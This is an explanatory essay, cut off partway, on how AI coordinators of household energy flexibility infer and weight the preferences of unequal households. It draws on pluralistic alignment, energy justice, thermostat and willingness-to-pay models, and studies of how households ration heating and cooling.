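# Whose preferences count when AI systems aggregate the demands of unequal users

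## AI coordinators, pluralistic alignment and energy justice

An AI coordinator is software that learns the preferences of many users and decides for all of them together. Energy companies use such software to set when cars charge, when home batteries discharge and how warm houses stay. It learns mainly from how much electricity people use, when they use it and how they respond to price changes. A household with an electric car and a battery can respond within minutes, so it supplies far more of this evidence than a household with one heater and a tight budget, which may have no electricity use it can shift to another time. When decisions follow these responses, the preferences of better-equipped households count for more, even if nobody chose to weight them that way.

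Research on pluralistic alignment and energy justice helps to judge the result when an AI system aggregates the demands of unequal users. Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems serve people whose values and preferences differ. Energy justice is a framework for examining who gets the benefits and burdens of energy systems, whose needs are recognised and who takes part in decisions.

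### One evening on one street

On an invented street in a British town, it is five o'clock on a cold January evening. Britain's peak hours run from four to seven, according to the UK government's *Clean flexibility roadmap* (2025), and the local network is close to its limit. A company called an aggregator has promised to relieve it. An aggregator pools the flexibility of many small electricity users, meaning their ability to change when or how much they use, and sells it to the grid or the market. Homes need a go-between because the buyers deal in large amounts. *Fair Aggregation in Virtual Power Plants* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Consolidated Edison, a New York utility that pays $18 a month for each kilowatt of reduction a customer commits to, but only from 50 kW upwards, which is about seven car chargers running at once. A virtual power plant is a group of many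 home batteries, cars and appliances that an aggregator runs together so that they serve the grid like one power station.

This evening the aggregator must cut demand on the grid by 12 kW for two hours, and it pays households £1 per kilowatt-hour (the energy that one kilowatt uses in an hour). Three of the street's four homes have joined. The family at number 1 has an electric car charging at 7.4 kW and a wall battery that can supply 3 kW. The retired couple at number 2 have a 2 kW heat pump. The tenant at number 3 warms one room with a 2 kW electric heater on a smart plug. Number 4 has an old meter and no device that the software could switch.

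The software starts with the family's car and battery. The car needs six hours on the charger and nobody will drive it before seven in the morning, so the family will not notice a two-hour delay. Together the car and battery provide 10.4 kW, and the last 1.6 kW has to come from turning down someone's heating. Last winter the couple overrode the software almost every time it lowered their heat pump, and the tenant never overrode it, so the software turns down the tenant's heater. The family earns £20.80 and notices no change, the tenant earns £3.20 and sits in a cold room, and the couple earn nothing and stay warm.

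The tenant may not mind the cold, or may mind it very much but need the £3.20. The software's record is the same in either case and shows no override.

### From meter readings to a decision

A smart meter logs consumption every half hour, a battery reports its charge, a charger reports when a car is plugged in, and a thermostat logs each time someone reverses a command. Chen and colleagues note that aggregators typically monitor cars and batteries directly, and may estimate other responses with predictive models. The program must use these records to forecast how much electricity each home would have used anyway, because a cut can only be measured against that forecast. It must also predict how far the home would depart from the forecast for a given reward.

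Chen and colleagues write the second forecast as a small piece of economics. A household that supplies an amount of energy *D* at price *p* gains

U = pD − C(D)

where *C(D)* is the cost to the household of going without that energy, in discomfort, inconvenience or lost opportunity. Each extra unit costs more to give up than the last. The household therefore supplies nothing if the price is below the cost of the first unit, everything it can if the price exceeds the cost of the last, and otherwise stops at the point where one more unit would cost exactly the price. The aggregator moves first, setting its prices with these responses in mind. On the street, £1 is far above the cost of a delayed car charge, so number 1 supplies all it has. For the couple, £1 is too little for even the first unit of lost heat.

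However, *C* is an amount of money, so a low *C* can mean either that the tenant hardly minds the cold or that a pound is worth a lot to them. The formula works equally well for an aggregator in both cases, but anyone who wants to know what the tenant prefers has to tell them apart.

In economics, a *revealed preference* is one inferred from what a person does, such as the couple's overrides, and a *stated preference* is one that a person reports, for example in a survey. The tenant might well say "I would rather be warm", but nobody has asked. *Willingness to pay* is the most money a person would give up for something. If the couple turned down £3.20 to keep their heating on, warmth that evening was worth at least £3.20 to them. That figure depends on their means as well as on how cold they felt.

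Some programs leave the decision to the household and only change the price. A *time-of-use price* varies with the hour, so that a kilowatt-hour costs more at six in the evening than at three in the morning. Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) tested language models as household schedulers on a British tariff with 48 different prices a day. The models received the prices, a weather forecast, an estimate of solar output and the home's usual demand, and had to schedule a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charge. Over seven days they achieved 96.7 to 98.0 per cent of the savings that the mathematically best schedule would make over a simple off-peak timer. In some runs a model explained a deadline correctly but then committed a schedule that broke it, so Jonah and colleagues want separate software to check every schedule before it takes effect. The schedulers minimised the net bill, and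 a household's wishes had no influence on the outcome unless someone had entered them as a deadline or a limit.

El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Demand Response*, also built the aggregator's side. In their simulation, an operator wants 3 kW between 17:00 and 19:00. An aggregator agent, itself a language model, picks the most suitable home from its list of registered households and sends it a request. The home's own agent then computes the cheapest battery schedule for the day twice, once as usual and once with the battery forced to deliver the 3 kW. It explains the extra cost and the payment to the householder in plain words, and the householder accepts or refuses. The exchange takes less than 12 seconds.

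This proof of concept provides little evidence of how real people would answer. The aggregator agent looks for homes by registered capacity, so it never asks homes with nothing to register. El Makroum and colleagues also point out that voluntary sign-up for household schemes rarely exceeds 20 per cent, so the data leave out most people. The researchers Powells and Fell call a household's capacity to be flexible its flexibility capital, and this does much to determine, before any software runs, whether the household's preferences are counted.

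### How much of this exists

Language-model agents that negotiate with homes are still prototypes, but virtual power plants are already operating at scale. North America has about 37.5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity across roughly 2,000 schemes, according to a 2025 estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie cited in Heatmap News' *Google Bets Big on Virtual Power Plants With 1 Gigawatt Voltus Deal* (2026). A year earlier the total was 33 GW, according to Energy-Storage.news' *North American virtual power plants added 4.5GW of new capacity in 2024* (2025). Cost explains much of the appeal. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that virtual power plants in the United States cost $43 per kilowatt a year, 38 per cent less than large batteries and 57 per cent less than gas plants that run only at peaks.

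Homes still provide only a small share of the capacity that virtual power plants sell in wholesale markets. The American Public Power Association, summarising the same Wood Mackenzie research, puts that share at 10.2 per cent, up from 8.8 per cent in 2024. Companies are now pushing hard to expand household capacity. *3 home energy providers offer 16.8 GW of distributed capacity to utilities* (Martucci, 2026) reports that three firms offered that amount of household capacity to utilities and data-centre operators in June 2026, though the figure describes an offer rather than operating capacity. In October Google agreed to fund a further gigawatt in PJM, the grid region that covers parts of the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic, where the aggregator Voltus will enrol businesses and households and pay them directly or through bill credits. *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW*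 (Howland, 2026) puts the region's revenue from paid cuts in demand at $523.6 million in 2025, up 240 per cent in a year.

Britain's plans depend much more heavily on households. The UK government counts 1.6 GW of what it calls consumer-led flexibility in 2024 and wants 10 to 12 GW by 2030. It prints a scenario from the National Energy System Operator (NESO) beside its target that breaks the total down by source.

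| Source of flexible demand in Britain | 2024 (GW) | 2030 scenario (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Industry and commerce | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Household appliances | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Smart car charging | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Cars that feed power back to the grid | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Thermal storage | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| District heating | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.6 | 10.3 |

Industry and commerce supply half of today's 1.6 GW but only about a tenth of the growth. Nearly all the remaining growth has to come from cars, appliances and heat. The baseline depends on how it is defined. Elsewhere, NESO starts from 2.5 GW in 2023, and the 1.6 GW excludes electric storage heaters, which charge at off-peak hours and could have added another 6.9 GW.

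People without such devices cannot close the gap just by being willing to cut their use. In the winter of 2024 to 2025, about two million British homes and businesses took part in the Demand Flexibility Service, which pays users to cut consumption at set times. The operator accepted bids for 5.4 gigawatt-hours over 44 events. That is about 2.7 kilowatt-hours per participant for the winter, which the car at number 1 draws in 22 minutes of charging.

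Britain is introducing the metering that coordinators need at the same time. The *Clean Flexibility Roadmap Update* (2026) from DESNZ, Britain's energy ministry, reports that more than 11.3 million smart meters had moved to half-hourly settlement by mid-June 2026. Under this system, a supplier pays for what its customers used in each half hour instead of for an estimated pattern. The programme should reach every meter by May 2027. The national research funder has also opened a £25 million competition for AI and digital tools that increase flexible demand, with projects due to start in January 2027.

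### Pluralistic alignment

AI alignment usually means closing the gap between what people want and a system's learned model of what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes it this way and names reinforcement learning from human feedback as arguably the most common method. People judge a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. This is simple when people want the same thing, but *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) objects that the method implicitly fits a model to the average preference and treats the differences between people as noise. For example, if half the homes on a street want 18 degrees and half want 22, a system fitted to the average would choose 20, which neither half wants.

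Sorensen and colleagues separate three things that a pluralistic system could do, with language models as their test case.

*Overton pluralism* is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model answers a question with every reasonable answer instead of picking one. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. If asked how a household should trade warmth against cost in winter, such a model would set out several defensible policies. The difficulty is deciding which answers to include, since a careless choice presents weak positions as equal to strong ones.

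*Steerable pluralism* means that a model faithfully reflects a particular perspective when someone asks it to. Formally, it receives a question *x* and an attribute *a*, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value, and its response must follow from *a*. Personalisation is one example, as when a coordinator lets number 2 put comfort first and number 1 put income first. Somebody must still decide which attributes to offer, and broad ones ("pensioner", "tenant") encourage stereotyping.

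*Distributional pluralism* means that a model gives each answer as often as a reference population would. If 70 per cent of a group would answer yes, the model should answer yes 70 per cent of the time. This suits simulations and opinion research, but it also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their frequency. Nobody has agreed on the reference population for a general-purpose system. Sorensen and colleagues found early evidence that standard alignment training makes models match populations less closely.

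Researchers have since built methods for each kind. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to produce the range of views directly, whereas earlier work needed several models and a summariser. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues are sceptical of the larger project in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They argue that societies work because they have ways of settling conflicts among people who continue to disagree, and that a search for shared objectives may end with one group imposing its values on the others.

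Their point applies with more force to a street's energy coordinator than to a chat assistant. A chat assistant can give the couple one answer and the tenant another without either losing, but the coordinator has to get 12 kW from someone. If the households' instructions add up to only 10.4 kW, it can't follow them all, and steerability offers no guidance on whose instruction should give way.

### Energy justice

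Energy justice starts from that kind of conflict. Sovacool, Carley and Kiesling (2024), in *Energy justice beyond the wire*, trace it to Aristotle, whose forms of justice included sharing benefits and burdens fairly and giving each person their due. It also draws on John Rawls's principle that inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. A more recent influence is environmental justice, which applied equitable treatment to environmental benefits and burdens. Philosophers have long disagreed over whether fairness requires equal access to a process or particular material results, and the modern framework includes both.

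It has three tenets. *Distribution* concerns who receives the benefits and who bears the costs: £20.80 and no discomfort at number 1, £3.20 and a cold room at number 3. *Recognition* concerns whose needs and circumstances the system acknowledges at all. A home that runs an oxygen concentrator has a steady evening load, and a half-hourly reading looks much the same whether the load keeps someone alive or heats a hot tub. *Procedure* concerns who takes part in making the rules, and whether the process is impartial and open. None of the four households had a say in the rule that a record of overrides protects a home from the next cut. (Some scholars find the three tenets too few or too narrow, and Sovacool and colleagues themselves add harm to future generations and to other species.)

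Their account of the Texas blackouts of February 2021 shows how a sensible rule can produce an unequal result. More than 4.5 million people lost power. Areas with large communities of colour had a 47 per cent chance of an outage, compared with 11 per cent for predominantly white areas. This was partly because grid operators first protect areas with hospitals, police stations and water treatment plants. The rule doesn't mention race, but communities of colour have fewer of these facilities nearby.

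Brandon Owens, founder of the platform AIxEnergy, expects AI to repeat the pattern. He describes a power-restoration program that reconnects warehouses before nursing homes because its objective rewards economic output, and a forecast that mistakes low past consumption in a poor district for low demand. He offers these as opinion and documents no case of either, but the forecasting example extends the tenant's problem to a whole district.

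### Coverage and weight

Work on pluralistic alignment is mostly about whether a system can represent a view, while energy justice is about what happens to the person who holds it. A system can represent everyone's views well and still serve some of those people badly. Suppose the street's coordinator stores an accurate profile of every household, including number 4, and has to balance their wishes. If it counts homes, each household gets a quarter of the weight. If it counts the power it can control, number 1 gets 72 per cent, numbers 2 and 3 get 14 per cent each, and number 4 gets none. All four views are represented in both cases. It remains unclear what should set the weights, and whether anyone chose them or they simply followed from the equipment each home has.

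## What behaviour and price response reveal about a person

Software needs an estimate of what each household wants before it can weigh one against another. The tenant's record, which contains no overrides, reflects both a wish for warmth and a need for money, and a short formula shows how the two combine.

### Want divided by means

Let *v* stand for how much a warm evening matters to someone, in whatever unit measures how well their life is going. Let λ (lambda) stand for their marginal utility of money, which is how much one more pound is worth to them in the same unit. Paying *p* pounds then costs them λp. They will pay for the warm evening as long as *v* is at least λp, so the most they will pay is

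willingness to pay = v/λ

This is also the least they would accept to give up the evening, provided the sums are too small to change λ. The household's cost *C(D)* in the aggregator's formula implicitly depends on the same λ.

Poorer people have a higher λ, the marginal utility of money, because they would spend the next pound on something more urgent. Economists often assume that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of income, which makes λ inversely proportional to income. A household with a third of another's income then has three times its λ.

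Suppose a warm evening is worth 12 units to both the couple at number 2 and the tenant, and that λ is 2 for the couple and 6 for the tenant. The couple's price for a cold evening is £6 and the tenant's is £2. When the aggregator offers £3.20, the couple refuse and the tenant accepts, although they want warmth equally. Suppose also that a well-paid neighbour has the couple's λ of 2 but doesn't much mind the cold, so *v* is only 4. The neighbour's price is also £2, so the neighbour accepts and leaves the same record as the tenant.

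### The thermostat example

A thermostat makes the problem easier to see, because it gives a temperature instead of a yes or a no. Suppose the couple and the tenant live in identical flats and both feel best at 20 °C. Each household picks the temperature *T* that minimises

a(T* − T)² + λcT

Here T* is the ideal temperature. The squared part is discomfort: two degrees too cold is four times as bad as one degree too cold, and *a* sets how much the person minds. The rest is the heating bill, at a cost of *c* per degree, which λ converts from pounds into wellbeing. Turning the heating down slightly saves λc per degree and adds 2a(T* − T) of discomfort per degree. At the best setting these are equal, which gives

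T = T* − λc/(2a)

If λc/(2a) is one degree for the couple, they settle at 19 °C, one degree below their ideal of 20 °C. The tenant has the same ideal but three times the λ, and so settles at 17 °C. A learning program that uses the couple's λ for everyone will add only one degree to the tenant's 17 °C and estimate the tenant's ideal as 18 °C. If someone later gives it a budget for keeping people comfortable, it will heat the tenant's flat to 18 °C, two degrees below the tenant's actual ideal.

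Doubling the price of heat leads to a worse mistake.

| | Couple | Tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal temperature | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Setting at the old price | 19 °C | 17 °C |
| Setting at double the price | 18 °C | 14 °C |
| Response to the price rise | 1 degree | 3 degrees |
| Added discomfort | 3a | 27a |

An aggregator looking for flexible homes would rank the tenant well above the couple because the tenant's response is three times as large. But the tenant's discomfort has risen nine times as much, and an aggregator that observes only the response cannot distinguish hardship from flexibility.

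Only the ratio of λ to *a* enters the formula, so someone with the couple's income who minded the cold a third as much would set the same temperatures as the tenant at every price. Poor insulation makes the setting even harder to interpret, because it raises *c* and lowers the setting even if the person's wants and income are average.

### Which data would separate want from means

More records of the same kind would not help much. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, AI systems that learn from choices commonly assume "Boltzmann rationality". People usually pick the better option but sometimes err, and the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). The number β measures consistency: at zero the person chooses at random, and as it grows the person almost always takes the better option. Applied to the street,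 the chance that someone accepts *p* pounds for a cold evening is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(v − λp)))

The chance is exactly one half when *p* equals v/λ. Observing the tenant's choices on a thousand evenings at varied prices would therefore reveal their willingness to pay almost to the penny, but not *v*, because the choices depend only on the products βv and βλ. The curve is the same when *v* is 12, λ is 6 and β is 1 as when *v* is 4, λ is 2 and β is 3. The same choices could come from a poor tenant who wants warmth badly or from a better-off one who wants it less and chooses more consistently.

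Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a general weakness of revealed preference, which is that many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal at any moment. He cites the computer scientists Ng and Russell, who call this degeneracy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations can't rule out absurd ones, such as that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible, and conclude that a learner needs richer assumptions about how people decide, which have to come from outside the data.

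Several kinds of extra data would help with the thermostat, and price changes are the easiest to obtain. A straight line through the tenant's 17 °C at the old price and 14 °C at double the price reaches 20 °C at a price of zero, which is the correct ideal. But this method assumes that the formula holds far outside the range of prices anyone has paid. It also assumes that λ stays constant, but a large price rise makes people poorer and so raises λ, which would push the estimate above 20 °C.

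Even a perfect estimate of T* can't separate λ from *a*, but a change in money without a change in price can. If the tenant receives £300 and turns the heating up, lack of money was keeping the temperature down. Someone on the couple's income who doesn't mind the cold would hardly react, because £300 is a smaller share of their income. An aggregator could also pay the whole bill for a while and watch where the thermostat settles, or ask people directly. It would also need to survey each building to find out what a degree costs there.

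### Evidence that people ration themselves

In 2024, occupants of 17.6 million out of 132.5 million US homes reported living at temperatures they considered unhealthy, according to the US Energy Information Administration. The share was about 32 per cent among households with incomes under $10,000 and 3.5 per cent among those with $200,000 or more.

Researchers have also looked for rationing in meter data instead of relying on what people report. Cong, Nock and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling hidden energy poverty using the energy equity gap*, used four years of hourly electricity readings from about 6,000 households in Arizona. For each household they fitted a curve of daily consumption against outdoor temperature, allowing for the price plan, weekday, month and holidays. The lowest point of the curve is roughly the outdoor temperature at which the air conditioning comes on. Depending on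 the year, this temperature was 2.6 to 4.2 °C (4.7 to 7.5 °F) higher for the median household in the poorest of eight income groups than for the median household in the richest.

For 2015 to 2016, the method flagged 300 of 4,577 households as energy poor or energy insecure. A common test counts a household as energy poor if it spends at least 10 per cent of its income on energy. That test flagged 141 households, and hardly any were on both lists. People who successfully ration energy have small bills, so a test based on spending misses them.

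But this method assumes that rich and poor want the same indoor temperature. Cong and colleagues take the richest group's behaviour as the ideal and treat any delay beyond it as a possible sign of constraint. In the thermostat formula, they hold T* equal and attribute the whole difference to means, but a learner could fit the same meter readings by holding λ equal and attributing the difference to taste. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may differ, for example with age, and that even thermostat data would not settle the matter, because people also set thermostats with their budgets in mind. *Indoor Thermal Environments, Cooling Access, and Energy Burden in New Orleans, LA* reports a related difficulty with measurements taken inside people's homes. Without hours of use, these measurements could not distinguish a weak air conditioner from one that the occupants were switching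 off.

Winter data complicate the picture further. Huang, Nock and colleagues (2023), in *Inequalities across cooling and heating in households*, studied a year of readings from northern Illinois, covering 418,255 homes for cooling and 22,628 with electric heating. In summer the poorest group again waited longer, by 1.7 °C. In winter, however, poorer households started heating *earlier*, at outdoor temperatures of 56 to 58 °F against 52 to 54 °F for richer ones, which is the opposite of what Huang and colleagues expected. They still see rationing in the totals, because the median home in the richest group used 64 per cent more electricity over the heating season than the median home in the poorest. Draughty buildings could explain the early start and smaller homes some of the low use. (In Chicago, richer areas also used more electricity per square foot, so size can't be the whole explanation.)

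In a sample of 51 Michigan homes, low-income households chose similar temperatures to richer ones but lived in less efficient buildings, according to an abstract that the US National Science Foundation's repository lists beside *Powering fairness in climate adaptation capabilities*. The thermostat formula implies that a household that has less money, pays more per degree and still chooses the same temperature wants warmth more than a richer one does. A learner that used only the temperature setting would miss this too.

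### What happens when the price changes

Following the same homes through a price change is a better test, since a person's ideal temperature probably changes little from one winter to the next. Hanmer and Zapata-Webborn (2023), in *Settling for colder homes as energy prices rise*, compared the thermostat settings that 4,202 British households reported before and after the price rises of 2022. The average setting fell from 20.2 to 19.2 °C. The share of homes set below 18 °C, the minimum that British health guidance recommends for living rooms in winter, rose from 6.7 to 15.2 per cent.

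In 276 of these homes, people said that they couldn't keep the living room comfortably warm and that the cost of fuel was a reason. These households had started at about the same temperature as everyone else, but they cut it by 1.93 degrees, almost twice the average, to 18.24 °C. The pattern resembles the example of the couple and the tenant, although the comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the researchers identified the group after the price rise, when people who had turned the heating down furthest were more likely to say they were cold.

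Income predicted the response much less well than the two survey questions about comfort and cost. Households with less than £10,000 a year cut by 1.36 degrees and those with more than £100,000 by 0.79, but Hanmer and Zapata-Webborn found no significant difference between income bands in the likelihood of cutting at all. Rent, debts and dependants also affect how much a pound is worth to someone, so a coordinator that used only income would misjudge that value for many people.

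Across the whole population, the difference in price response between rich and poor is far smaller than the factor of three in the thermostat example. *The welfare effects of price shocks and household relief packages* (2025) reports that British households cut energy consumption by 15 per cent on average when a change in the price cap raised prices by 45 per cent in April 2022. Higher-income households were only slightly less responsive. That estimate is for household energy as a whole, including heating fuel. For electricity alone, the pattern can reverse. In Finland, during the same crisis, low-income households had the least scope to cut electricity use and showed the most financial strain, according to Naked Capitalism's *Causal evidence on cost of living shocks* (2026).

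In *Losing energy*, Leather and Rajham (2026) compared neighbourhoods in England and Wales. In 2022 the richest tenth cut electricity by almost two-thirds more than the poorest tenth, but cut gas by 15 per cent less. Their explanation is that richer families had more electrical equipment to turn off (80 per cent of the richest households own a dishwasher, against 27 per cent of the poorest), while many poorer families were already using electricity only for cooking, lighting and laundry. Gas use, by contrast, can be cut at any income by turning the heating down and being cold. After controls for housing, insulation, climate and age, income was still the strongest predictor of how much gas a neighbourhood cut, but the effect was modest. Areas near the bottom of the income ranking cut 1.8 percentage points more than areas near the top.

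The thermostat formula doesn't capture this because it lets the temperature fall without limit. Real households reach a floor below which they can't or won't go. A coordinator can therefore see two opposite responses to poverty. A poor household that can still cut its heating responds strongly to price and looks as if it doesn't mind using less. Once it reaches the floor, it stops responding and looks like a household that values its remaining consumption highly and has no money worries.

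### What people do when someone else pays

The Warm Home Prescription, a British trial, made heating almost free for patients who had conditions that cold makes worse and could not afford enough heating. Health workers identified the patients, and an energy charity paid their predicted heating bills. Smith and Wilson (2023), in *Warm Homes Prescription Impact and Value for Money Report*, evaluated the winter of 2022 to 2023, when 823 patients took part. Before the scheme, 53 per cent of those surveyed heated their homes only sometimes, rarely or never. Once it was paying, temperature loggers in patients' rooms showed that, on average, they kept their homes at a healthy and fairly steady temperature day and night. Energy Systems Catapult, which invented the scheme, reports that more than four in five recipients kept their homes warmer.

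For these patients at least, low consumption had been a poor guide to what they wanted. But the survey had no control group, and nobody logged temperatures before the payments started. Patients also received advice about healthy temperatures, and some got better heating controls. Part of the change may have come from learning that cold was harming them, which would have changed what they wanted as well as their means of getting it.

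Efficient equipment has a similar effect on a smaller scale, because it lowers the cost per degree. *Powering fairness in climate adaptation capabilities* examined air-conditioner rebates in Tallahassee, Florida, using data on more than 138,000 households. Seasonal energy costs fell as a share of income in better-off homes but did not change significantly in homes from a programme for underserved neighbourhoods. The paper suggests that the poorer households may have used the new units more, giving up part of the saving for a more comfortable home. People who had been rationing their cooling would behave this way, although the study did not measure use of the units directly.

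### Preferences that adapt to hardship

All these tests are meant to find an ideal temperature that hardship has hidden but not changed. Hardship may also change the ideal itself. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, whom Gabriel quotes, observed that someone with few opportunities and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone from a more fortunate background. Philosophers call the result an *adaptive preference*. If years of cold have lowered the tenant's T* from 20 to 18 °C, the tenant will heat the flat only to 18 °C even when heating is free, and will honestly report being comfortable.

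A Dutch trial of energy coaching shows how hard energy poverty is to detect. None of the energy-poor households in *Assessing the impact of energy coaching with smart technology interventions* described themselves as energy poor. One woman began to spend more on heating after a smart meter showed her what her appliances really used, and she was pleased about it, saying "I'm not as scared anymore to put on the heater." She had been responding to a partly imagined price, and an AI system that inferred her preferences from her earlier heating use would have recorded that she preferred a cold house.

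Something similar could be happening on a larger scale in England and Wales. By the end of 2024 energy prices had fallen almost a third from their peak in real terms, yet the poorest neighbourhoods had reversed only a sixth of their cuts in gas use. Residents may have got used to the cold. But prices were still high, other bills had risen, and some homes had better boilers, so Leather and Rajham's figures are weak evidence of adaptation. Patients in the Warm Home Prescription turned the heating up once they could, which is evidence that adaptation is often incomplete.

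Sen's answer was to judge people's lives by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, rather than by how far they get what they have come to want. Martha Nussbaum, who developed the approach alongside him, argued that some capabilities matter for everyone, including bodily health and adequate shelter. On this view, the tenant's ability to keep a room at a safe temperature matters whether or not the tenant asks for heat. A coordinator could apply this idea by never letting a room fall below 18 °C.

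An obvious objection to a fixed minimum temperature is that it is paternalistic, because some people prefer a cool house. Among British households with incomes above £100,000, 9 per cent set their thermostats below 18 °C, and few of them can have been short of money for heating. In the lowest income band, the figure was 28 per cent. A fixed minimum would protect many of the poorer households, but it would also overrule some people in both groups who prefer a cooler home. The objection is much weaker if the rule only stops the *aggregator* from going below 18 °C and leaves residents free to do so themselves, though those residents would still lose the payments they could have earned.

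Gabriel raises further objections to revealed preference that apply even to people with plenty of money. Behaviour gives reliable information only about situations people have faced, so the overrides a household makes in a mild winter are poor evidence of what it would need in a five-day freeze. People also choose things that harm them, because they don't know the risk or give too much weight to the present. Some preferences are about how other people should live, and a system that counts every preference automatically would count those too. Gabriel grants that behavioural data has advantages, since it is available, updates quickly, and has been studied by economists for decades, but he sees no good reason to treat it as authoritative about what an AI system ought to do.

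### When choices guide an AI better than instructions

If behaviour misleads, an AI system can instead ask people what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether asking works better and found that, on average, it didn't. The 267 American participants each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and real money depended on the outcome. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's choices and another copy the written instructions. Each copy then predicted what the participant would choose in 13 new pairs.

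The copy given past choices was right 74 per cent of the time, the copy given instructions 71 per cent, and a copy given no information about the participant 65 per cent. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions, as long as the choices came from the harder questions. The results were similar when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4.

Poor wording explains most of the gap. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73 per cent, which was not statistically different from using the choices directly. Participants wrote 239 characters on average and Claude wrote 1,546. Participants tended to use words like "highest" and "chance", while Claude's instructions more often mentioned expected value.

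The results also varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of participants, instructions for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. Choices helped most with people whose decisions don't fit the standard theory of rational choice. For example, someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. The second pair of odds is the first divided by four, so under the standard theory the preference should not change. The economist Maurice Allais described such reversals in 1953. Among participants who showed none, the two methods did about equally well. Each additional reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for instructions but only 2.6 for choices, perhaps because complicated preferences are harder to put into words than to act on.

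Participants were also bad at telling which method suited them. When they had to choose between the two agents and one was more accurate, 56 per cent chose it, which is not significantly above chance. Letting each household decide whether the coordinator should follow what it says or how it has behaved would therefore not reliably give people the more accurate version.

This is good evidence against assuming that a text box will fix the tenant's problem. It is much weaker evidence that behaviour reveals what people want, because the experiment scored each agent on how well it predicted further choices. A program that predicted the tenant's 17 °C every evening would score perfectly on that test and still be wrong about the tenant's ideal temperature. Ellis and Huang say that evaluation becomes harder where stated and revealed preferences diverge, as they may when people put too much weight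 on the present or give answers that sound respectable.

Questions have weaknesses of their own. It would be cheap to ask the tenant what temperature they would choose if heating were free, but Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, warn in their review of ways to learn people's attitudes to risk that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones. Still, a question can distinguish cases that look identical in the record. "Were you too cold last night, and did you need the money?" takes the tenant a few seconds to answer. (Researchers have also built AI agents from long interviews, which collect far more than a short instruction does.)

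When a person's choices conflict with their instructions, which of the two a coordinator follows may depend partly on its language model. When a participant's choices and instructions pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time if it had both, and GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. A tenant who wrote "keep my room at 20" but never overrode a heating cut might therefore get a warm room with one supplier's software and a cold one with another's.

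## Who is able to respond and who appears in the data

Software can follow a household's choices or instructions only if it receives them, and it receives neither from number 4 on the invented street. The other three homes all appear in the records, but they differ greatly in what they can do when the aggregator asks for a cut and in how much the cut burdens them.

### Flexibility capital

Powells and Fell (2019) developed the idea of flexibility capital in *Flexibility capital and flexibility justice in smart energy systems*, drawing partly on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Bourdieu argued that knowledge, personal connections and reputation work as capital alongside money, because people can convert one into another (Libertson, 2024, *The Stories of User Flexibility*). A household that can shift its electricity use can likewise turn that ability into money, once somebody is willing to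 pay for it.

The technical sources of flexibility capital are equipment such as batteries, electric cars and smart appliances. The social source is people's freedom to change when they do things, for example by washing clothes at midday instead of in the evening. In *How fair is flexibility?*, Fell (2019) mentions limits on this freedom such as strict working hours, caring responsibilities and thin walls that make people reluctant to run a washing machine late. He and Powells expect richer households to rely mostly on equipment and poorer ones mostly on changing their routines.

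People usually give up more comfort when they have to rearrange their lives than when they have a battery. A battery stores electricity for later, so the family at number 1 can stop drawing from the grid at six o'clock and still cook dinner. Without storage, people have to move the activity or stop it. The tenant's smart plug is a technical device, but it stores no energy, so the room starts to get cold as soon as the software turns down the heater.

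Fell gives two reasons why poorer households may have less choice about being flexible in when they use energy. They need the saving more, so an offer that a richer household could ignore may feel like an obligation. Someone else may also control the equipment, as when a landlord signs tenants up to a scheme. If they can't shift their use, poorer people may fall into energy poverty, while richer people pay a little more and hardly notice.

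Powells and Fell claim that when a network is close to its limit, any home that keeps using electricity depends on another home using less. Richer people may therefore have a better service *because* poorer people accept a worse one. On the street, the aggregator needed its last 1.6 kW from either the couple or the tenant, and the couple stayed warm because the tenant used less.

The 2019 paper makes an argument and reports no measurements. In a discussion recorded in CREDS's *Transcript* (2021), Powells called it a "provocation" meant to open a conversation. Other researchers asked whether people can accumulate flexibility as they accumulate Bourdieu's kinds of capital, and in what unit anyone could measure it. Powells answered that flexibility looks more like a service people have to perform again each time than a good they own. On that view, a coordinator would be wrong to treat last winter's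 response as a stock it can draw on this winter.

### Routines and other people

Libertson (2022), in *(No) room for time-shifting energy use*, argued that the concept of flexibility capital paid too much attention to resources and too little to how society organises time. He added social norms, conventions such as school and working hours, shared space, other people and bodily needs. Some activities have a fixed order, such as washing clothes before drying them, and others need several people at once, such as a family meal. People can shift when they use electricity only if they can work around these constraints.

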